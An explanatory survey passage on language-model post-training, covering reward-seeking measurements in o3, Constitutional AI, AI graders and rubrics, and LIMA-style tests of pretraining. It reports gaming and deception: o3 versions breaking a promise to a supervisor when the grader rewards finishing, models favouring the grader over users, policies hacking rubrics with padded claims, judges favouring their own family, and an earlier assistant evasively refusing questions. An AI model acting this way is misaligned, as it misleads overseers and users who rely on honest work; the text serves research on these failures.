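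Ordinary tests cannot distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that wants to do the task, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which the grader rewards a behaviour f and the developer wants the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

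$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

where each rate is how often that copy does f. The researchers did not simply state the grader's wishes in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish without that tool. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 percent.

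The same trend appeared in the average of 14 tests on harmless matters of programming style. Later versions more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the training had not just made the model more obedient in general.

Some evidence also suggests that the method measures what it should. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues' shorter account of the work, reports on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The grader gap averaged 86 points for one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. Another model, which had not learned to cheat as thoroughly, showed a smaller change.

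The o3 results come from a single training run, and it's unclear how far they apply to models after safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and reported that the effect did not appear. This counts against the idea that verifiable rewards always produce reward-seekers, though one negative result on a different model doesn't refute the finding for o3.

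### How unrewarded traits can spread

Training can strengthen a habit that no rule rewards. Suppose that, in the group of four answers, both correct answers include a remark about what the grader will check and neither wrong answer does. If the trait value is 1 for an answer with the remark and 0 for an answer without it, the average of advantage times trait is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so the update makes such remarks more common. If one correct answer and one wrong answer had the remark, the average would be (1 − 1)/4 = 0, and the update would have no consistent effect on how common such remarks are.

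*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 actions per prompt, traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively, although the reward didn't depend on them. This effect might explain some of the rise in sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured in OLMo 3 during training with automatically checked rewards.

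In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick for one kind of programming test is useless on a chemistry question, but working out what the grader rewards can help with both.

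*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a mathematical toy model. Even if the starting model very rarely reasons about its reward, enough variety in training can make this reasoning dominant. The toy model shows that the argument is coherent, but it cannot show how much variety a real language model would need.

### The return of agents

R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or calculator, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. Since then developers have moved to much longer tasks. In his November 2026 talk, Lambert showed figures from Microsoft AI for a million training attempts on a single day.

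| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Using tools | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

*Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 147 training environments with 2.2 million tasks in fields including software, finance and healthcare. Its developers focused on tasks that need many steps. They chose environments by how fast the model was improving in them, so those it had mastered came up less often.

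Training an agent this way is much closer to the 2018 proposal than training a model to summarize Reddit posts was, because the agent's actions again determine what it sees next. The training algorithm also again has to determine which of many actions led to success. GRPO does this crudely. It gives every token in a successful attempt the same advantage, including tokens that were part of mistakes, so it takes many attempts to distinguish the useful actions from the rest.

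This reward is very different from the one Leike and colleagues proposed, which was a model of the user's wishes. A typical outcome reward comes from a test a developer prepared in advance. It depends only on the end result, whereas the ideal reward in the 2018 proof depended on the agent's whole history. Two histories with the same end result therefore get the same outcome reward, even if the agent broke a promise or deleted someone's files in one of them.

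Developers can add rules against particular kinds of misbehaviour, but only the kinds they anticipate. The return of agents has made side effects and cheating when unsupervised practical problems again. It does not test the 2018 hope that one accurate reward model would solve both problems, because a check on the outcome does not model what the user would object to.

### Training recipes from 2022 to 2026

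Lambert said in the talk that the standard recipe had changed more in the past year than in the three years before.

| Period | Example | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | InstructGPT | Supervised fine-tuning, a reward model, then reinforcement learning |
| 2024 | Llama 3, Tülu 3 | The same ingredients in more stages, with verifiable rewards added |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Large-scale reinforcement learning at the centre |
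| 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash | Many specialist models merged into one |

The 2026 recipe relies on distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. DeepSeek had already found in 2025 that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved more from imitating R1's answers than from its own reinforcement learning.

MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, introduced a version called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developers first fine-tune one shared model, then use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train copies of it as specialists in different domains. Finally, a single student model generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities the specialists assign to each token. This gives the student feedback throughout an answer, whereas a check on the outcome gives it one number at the end. Because the student learns from its own answers, the feedback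 also corrects the mistakes it actually makes.

According to Lambert, DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use this method. Each specialist can be trained with the kind of reward that suits its domain, so a model that learned mathematics from checked answers and one that learned conversation from preferences can both teach the same student.

### Where learned rewards remain

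Most requests to an assistant have no answer that a program can check. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) name the lack of reward signals as a main obstacle to extending reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming, and conclude that reward modeling is vital for other tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example of a task where a dependable reward is hard to build. DeepSeek's researchers hoped that a more robust reward model would eventually solve the problem.

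Developers therefore still use learned rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness, style and other qualities that require judgement. Developers of agents also need learned rewards, because a program can confirm that a report exists but not that it is good. Lambert said that training for such tasks now relies heavily on language models as graders.

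## Constitutional AI and graders that replace human judges

Developers were using language models as graders in training well before DeepSeek-R1. In December 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, in which a model's comparisons replaced human ones for the harmlessness part of an assistant's training. Training on human comparisons had made Anthropic's earlier assistant evasive, and after one objectionable request it could dodge questions for the rest of the conversation. It was also hard to tell from the comparisons what the training aimed for, since nobody can read and summarize tens of thousands of labels. The researchers wanted a short list of principles in plain English, which they could change without collecting new labels.

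### Principles instead of labels

1. A model that RLHF has made helpful, but not harmless, answers a prompt written to provoke bad behaviour. Asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers instruct the model to criticise its answer and then rewrite it. The new answer calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. This happens four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
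3. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads both, together with one of 16 principles for comparing answers, and picks the less harmful one. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
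5. A reward model trains on these choices, and the policy trains against the reward model as in ordinary RLHF.

The reward model learned from the feedback model's probabilities, not just its choices. If the feedback model gave answer A a 70 percent chance of being better, the training target was a score gap of 0.85 in A's favor, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to 70 percent. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, it put nearly all the probability on one answer, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Constitutional AI therefore limited these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

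The written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, asking directly for a better answer without them worked nearly as well.

The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI-generated comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43 percent of the comparisons.

### AI labels against human labels

The model trained on AI feedback was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged it more harmless than a model trained on human harmlessness labels, at the same level of helpfulness. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI feedback. Crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The people who produced the older training labels had no such instruction, so their labels rewarded evasion.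 The two models also started reinforcement learning from different points.

The policy could overoptimize the AI-trained reward model too. After too much training, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI and human labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They took existing sets of human comparisons, had a large PaLM 2 model label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. The AI labeller saw every pair in both orders, because the order affected its choice. They then used each reward model to train a policy, a PaLM 2 model much smaller than the labeller, and human evaluators judged the policies.

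| Result | Supervised fine-tuning only | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the fine-tuned model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the fine-tuned model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. The advantage in harmlessness is real, but it may reflect the quality of the human labels as much as that of the AI labels. The human labels came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, whose crowdworkers had often disagreed with the company's researchers. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

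"RLAIF vs. RLHF" also tested training without a reward model. A small PaLM 2 model rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60 percent of the time to those of a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small model's comparisons. One likely reason is that a general-purpose judge does not become outdated as the policy's answers change. In the helpfulness experiment, the judge was the same model that the policy started from, yet training still improved the policy, which beat the fine-tuned model 66 percent of the time. This is good evidence for the 2018 assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one.

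### Graders that write out their reasons

An ordinary reward model outputs a score without an explanation. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter grader that writes principles suited to the question, critiques each answer against those principles, and then scores each answer from 1 to 10. It was trained partly through reinforcement learning on existing preference data, with a reward of 1 if its highest score went to the answer marked as best and −1 otherwise.

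The grader writes different principles each time, so developers can run it repeatedly and add up the scores. Its average accuracy on four tests of reward models was 69.9 percent with one run, 71.0 percent with 32, and 72.8 percent when a second reward model threw out the worse half of the 32 judgements. A Bradley–Terry reward model built on the same base model, which gives scores without written reasons, averaged 68.6 percent. It did worse than the grader on two of the tests but beat it on the other two, one of which consists of questions with a checkable answer (66.7 percent against 59.8).

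### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A rubric splits quality into items that a grader can check one at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write a separate rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked the policy's answers against it. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where w_j is the weight of item j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With a single item that checks for the right answer, this becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

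One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. Suppose the policy does the calculation correctly, cites the patient's details, and recommends the full 780 without any warning.

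| Rubric item | Type | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first correction should be partial | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the lower dose | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
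| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids leaving out the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The answer gives dangerous advice, but its correct arithmetic earns it 1.7 of a possible 5.3 points, a reward of 0.32. Gunjal and colleagues trained with GRPO, so if the other answers in the group scored lower, training would make this one more likely.

Showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score worked better than adding up scores for the individual items. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored with rubrics written by physicians, a policy trained this way reached 35.9 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for a policy whose grader had no rubric. Training with rubrics written by physicians did no better (34.8 percent) than training with rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, but rubrics written without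 a reference answer did worse (32.0 percent).

These gains are partly due to the test itself, which also uses rubrics and had the same model as its grader. A smaller improvement on multiple-choice science questions is more independent evidence. Gunjal and colleagues did not include a reward model trained on human comparisons, so their results don't show that rubrics are better than RLHF.

Developers can also combine rubrics with verifiable rewards. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work in which the combination worked better than either one alone. It also cites work that used rubrics to penalise bad reasoning behind correct mathematical answers.

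The principles have grown from a list of 16 into long documents, such as Claude's constitution. OpenAI has described a method, deliberative alignment, that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and uses a grader with access to those rules during reinforcement learning.

### How often the graders are right

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models and AI judges in *RewardBench 2*. For most questions, the grader must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. The table compares the best performer, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, with the best general-purpose assistant used as a judge.

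| Skill | Skywork reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Following precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Treating equally good answers alike | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

In mid-2025, a small reward model could still beat a much larger judge on everything except mathematics. Scores on the test predicted well how useful a reward model would be for picking the best of 16 answers (a correlation of 0.87), but a high score does not guarantee good results from training with PPO. All reasonably good reward models led to similar policies, unless the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy or had learned from different prompts. In those cases, even top-scoring reward models often failed to help.

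Models agree with human preferences less often than they score correctly on *RewardBench 2*, which mostly measures correctness. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, with ties allowed. They gave the same task to 12 models, none newer than 2025. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict 68.8 percent of the time. Always giving the most common verdict for each criterion would have scored 66.0 percent, mainly because people called most pairs a tie on safety and truthfulness. On a measure that gives rare verdicts equal weight, Gemini scored 49.4 and that baseline scored 28.3. Only one person labelled each pair, so it's unclear how often a second person would have matched the first.

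The same study measured several biases:

- When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the judges kept their verdict only 65 percent of the time on average, though the best managed 87 percent.
- Judges chose the longer answer in 64.9 percent of comparisons and people in 60.2 percent. For overall quality, the gap grew to 9 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.
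- In nine of 12 pairings, judges favoured answers from their own model family, by 5 to 11 points.

Adding more judges does not remove such errors if the judges share them. When one of the five best judges was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69 percent of the time, and a majority vote of the five did slightly worse than Gemini alone. People also rarely catch the errors by reading a judge's explanation. When a judge's verdict was wrong, human readers who saw only the explanation reached the same wrong verdict 87 percent of the time and the correct one 2 percent of the time.

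Some of what looks like self-preference is ordinary error. A judge that cannot solve a question may pick its own wrong answer because it cannot tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by checking how the judge voted when the wrong answer came from another model. Only 51 percent of the earlier examples remained statistically significant, but these accounted for about 90 percent of the measured self-preference. The bias therefore seems real, though less widespread than earlier studies suggested.

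### Whether rubrics solve the problem

Graders do much better when the question is narrow. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a piece of work met a single rubric item. The best scored 94.7 percent on research reports and 89.4 percent on records of coding agents at work, which run to about 49,000 tokens. Human annotators scored 94.5 and 90.5 percent against the final agreed labels. But the researchers had removed subjective or unverifiable items, which most need human judgement.

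*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that, when given a rubric, small, cheap models graded exam answers as well as expensive ones and did not favour longer answers or those from their own model family. Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, and open-ended requests have no official answer. Models can still favour their own answers when a rubric leaves more room for judgement. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), one small Gemma model overrated its own HealthBench answers by nearly 11 points.

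Even a grader that applies every rubric item correctly can reward the wrong behaviour, because a policy can exploit whatever the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy whose answers got better when judged against the rubric and worse when judged generally. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), graders with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, while graders without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight was on items about whether an answer mentioned something. The policy learned to write longer answers packed with claims, and could meet some safety items by adding a stock line about seeing a doctor. Leike and colleagues had foreseen this kind of gap in 2018 with their example of a plagiarising novelist.

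### Is it still the same bet?

Researchers disagree about whether AI feedback is a version of RLHF or a replacement for it. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it inside the RLHF pipeline, where its best-known use is to supply comparisons for the reward model. The statistical treatment with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expresses the change as a substitution:

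$$P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;\longrightarrow\; P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

When an AI replaces the human judges, the rest of the method stays the same, and success depends on how closely the AI's preferences match people's. This describes Anthropic's 2022 experiment well, since Anthropic still trained a reward model and used human comparisons for helpfulness. It said it wanted to make human supervision more efficient rather than remove it. Leike and colleagues had not insisted on comparisons. They allowed for feedback in words and expected trained agents to help with the judging.

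The case for calling it a different method is that a person or model must first describe good behaviour in a principle or rubric. Researchers wanted comparisons in 2017 because people can recognise a good backflip without being able to describe one. A principle or rubric also relies on a pretrained model to interpret words like "ethical". Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as an alternative to preference-based methods. When a general-purpose judge scores answers directly, developers collect no new human comparisons and train no reward model, so little of the 2017 method remains except reinforcement learning on a learned judgement.

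The choice between these views depends partly on whether the judge itself relies on human comparisons. DeepSeek-GRM was trained on preference data, and the assistants that developers use as judges probably were too. If they are good judges because of that data, human comparisons still matter indirectly. But in Anthropic's main experiments, the feedback model was often a pretrained model with no preference training. On 438 test comparisons, the largest pretrained models did nearly as well with step-by-step reasoning as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This suggests that much of a judge's ability comes from pretraining, which favours the view that the method has changed.

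AI graders fit the 2018 proposal more easily than the 2017 method, because the proposal called for a reward that captures the user's intentions and left the form of the feedback open. But it relied on the user's own judgement to correct the reward model when it went wrong. With an AI grader, this happens only if people keep checking its judgements against their own.

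## LIMA and other tests of how much pretraining contributed

If a pretrained model can judge answers nearly as well as a reward model trained on human labels, pretraining may deserve much of the credit that RLHF usually gets. That credit covers three things: the model's abilities, its use of them when a person asks a question, and the reward model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Pretraining may have contributed a lot to one of these and less to another, and most experiments test only one.

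### Tuning a model on a thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little tuning an assistant needs. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 example answers, totaling about 750,000 tokens, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The questions varied, but all the answers were in the style of a helpful assistant.

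Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better on 65 percent of prompts against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The figure was 58 percent against Google's Bard, 46 percent against Claude and 43 percent against GPT-4, whose answers they preferred on the other 57 percent.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain this. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Their best evidence comes from test conversations. LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns when it was trained only on single questions and answers, and on 1 of 46 after the researchers added 30 example dialogues. Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught the model to converse,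 so it probably had most of that ability already. In experiments with a smaller model, more varied questions and better answers helped, but using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not.

The head-to-head results are weaker evidence about RLHF, because the rival models had different base models and the researchers did not test whether reinforcement learning would improve LIMA. Although LIMA used no reward model, human judgements of quality still influenced its training data. The 400 Stack Exchange answers were the top-voted replies to their questions, and the 150 pieces of creative writing came from highly upvoted Reddit posts.

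### How few word choices change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how tuning changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had a tuned model write an answer, then gave the base model the question and the answer up to each point and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. Across 1,000 questions, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens on which the two models differed most were mainly matters of style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The models mostly agreed on the words that carried the facts of an answer.

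These percentages understate the importance of tuning, because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written. If the base model wrote alone and matched the tuned model's choice 77.7 percent of the time at each step, it would match ten tokens in a row only 8 percent of the time. After the first difference it would be writing a different answer, and a single early word can decide whether that answer is a refusal or a set of instructions.

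Lin and colleagues also tried to make a base model act as an assistant without any tuning. They put a description of a good assistant and three example answers in its prompt, about 1,000 tokens in total. OpenAI's models graded the results from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for the version Meta had trained by RLHF and 3.33 for the base model with a bare template. At 7 billion parameters, the RLHF version scored higher than the prompted base model, 4.47 to 4.33.

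The researchers thought tuning might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents. They had modelled their three examples on ChatGPT's answers, with numbered lists and a friendly summary, and presumed that ChatGPT had learned this style from human feedback. So the prompt shows that a base model can adopt a popular style once someone has found it, and RLHF had probably helped to find this one.

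### Good style and wrong answers

Both papers relied on judges' impressions of answers, which can mislead. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and crowdworkers without expertise missed the errors.

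Using a larger base model improved results, but adding more imitation data hardly helped. This undermines the kind of evidence LIMA offered but supports its conclusion, since the missing ability had to come from better pretraining. The one exception was training on 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs in the style of one factual test, which greatly improved the score on that test. Tuning can therefore add or bring out a narrow skill.

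Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers. They tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7 percent right and the other 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4 percent of the time. (On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4o's preferences did agree with accuracy.)

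The researchers then sorted the mistakes of models tuned on different amounts of data. Formatting errors had almost stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as thousands more were added. They concluded that the hypothesis is too simple.

Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with the model's help:

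$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P a program that may use them. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a small change to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis holds if short programs are enough to reach the target score on many difficult tasks.

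A program of just 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's score on GSM8K from under 30 percent to 72.2 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the best program reached 67.6 percent with the pretrained weights, but it was about 625 kilobytes long. No program got past 1.1 percent when starting from random weights. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about one kilobyte made little difference, though the post-training data had included practice problems for GSM8K.

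Post-training therefore made it easy to reach the high scores that pretraining had made possible. The measure counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it, which can be hard even when the program is short.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

In early 2023, a heated argument about the value of RLHF broke out in the comments under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted Christiano's view that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, especially so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have.

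Christiano replied that OpenAI's models had improved considerably since GPT-3 in other ways. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models already were. Christiano thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Christiano's evidence came from two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was tuned by supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which was tuned by RLHF. Side-by-side comparisons suggested a real but modest difference. The comparison is imperfect because the models came out months apart and may have differed in other ways. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 partly on model-written answers that its labellers had given top marks, so the supervised model had learned from human ratings too. The gap between the models is therefore some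 evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, but much weaker evidence about the value of human judgements.

The InstructGPT experiments, which compared RLHF and supervised models of the same size, are a better-controlled test. Labellers clearly preferred the RLHF model, but its training also used more human data.

Habryka's other argument was about control. Good dialogues take a lot of work to write, and earlier chatbots had failed commercially because they said offensive or controversial things. A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka cited a guess that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF, and called the result economically unviable. Another commenter pointed out that average accuracy on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to how a model copes with people trying to abuse it.

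LIMA responded unsafely to 4 of 10 prompts with malicious intent, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. RLHF could therefore have improved the average answer modestly and the worst answers a lot, in which case both men were partly right. But the evidence about the worst answers consists only of a handful of test prompts and a guess about Sydney. Christiano later added a note to the post saying that RLHF was great but that he still thought people overestimated its effect compared with the alternatives.

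### Imitation and reinforcement learning when the rules change

Supervised training may also carry over less well to new situations than reinforcement learning does. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) took an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some supervised training and gave it either more supervised training or reinforcement learning with an automatic check. One task was a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

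| Success under the changed rule | Before | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

A score of 1.3 percent probably means that the model kept giving compass directions regardless of the prompt's instructions. This counts against the view that imitation is nearly as good as reinforcement learning. But the experiment trained the model on one narrow task, where imitation is most likely to produce a fixed response, while Christiano had in mind a wide range of good dialogues. The reward also came from a check of the output rather than a learned preference. Reinforcement learning still depended on supervised training to make the output format stable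 enough to check.

### Base models with many attempts

Reasoning models looked like the clearest case of post-training creating new abilities, since reinforcement learning had more than quadrupled R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem each time, its chance of at least one success is

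$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two test problems 10 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90 percent of the time but no longer solves the second.

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy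 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while success within 256 attempts fell.

The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. The base model also gave high probability to the answers that the trained model wrote. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its own base model at every number of attempts.

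So reinforcement learning in these experiments mostly selected among solutions that pretraining had made possible. That selection is valuable because a user normally sees one answer and cannot pick the right one out of 256. Whether a result counts as selecting a solution or creating one also depends on the number of attempts. If training raised the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in two, it would almost certainly look like a new ability in a test with 256 attempts.

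Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggested that larger-scale training, better exploration or multi-step interaction with an environment might go further. A 2026 reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argues that choosing the order of training problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

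### Gains from random rewards

A 2025 experiment suggested that the reward might hardly matter. Shao and others trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from something else.

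It was mostly confined to that family of models. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen gains largely disappeared on a newer test, AIME 2025. Researchers have offered three explanations:

- The limit on how far one update can change a token's probability may favour what the model already tends to do. For this model, that meant reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well.
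- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a new test that no model had seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Stronger models may simply lose less from rewarding wrong answers by accident, since they write fewer of them. Some models outside the Qwen family also gained.

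*Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) repeated the experiment and favours the second explanation. It adds that the usual prompt format was a poor fit for the Qwen base model, so the model's starting score was probably too low and part of the gain came from adapting to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination doesn't explain everything, because none of the datasets it used for training appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math.

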